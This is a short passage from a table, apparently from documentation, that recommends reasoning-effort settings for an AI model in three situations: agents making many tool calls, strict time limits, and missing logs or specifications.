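| An agent needs many tool calls | At least low, since turning reasoning off can cost more |
| A strict time limit applies | Medium or high, since xhigh may run out of time |
| The model lacks a log, file or specification | The current setting, with the missing information added |
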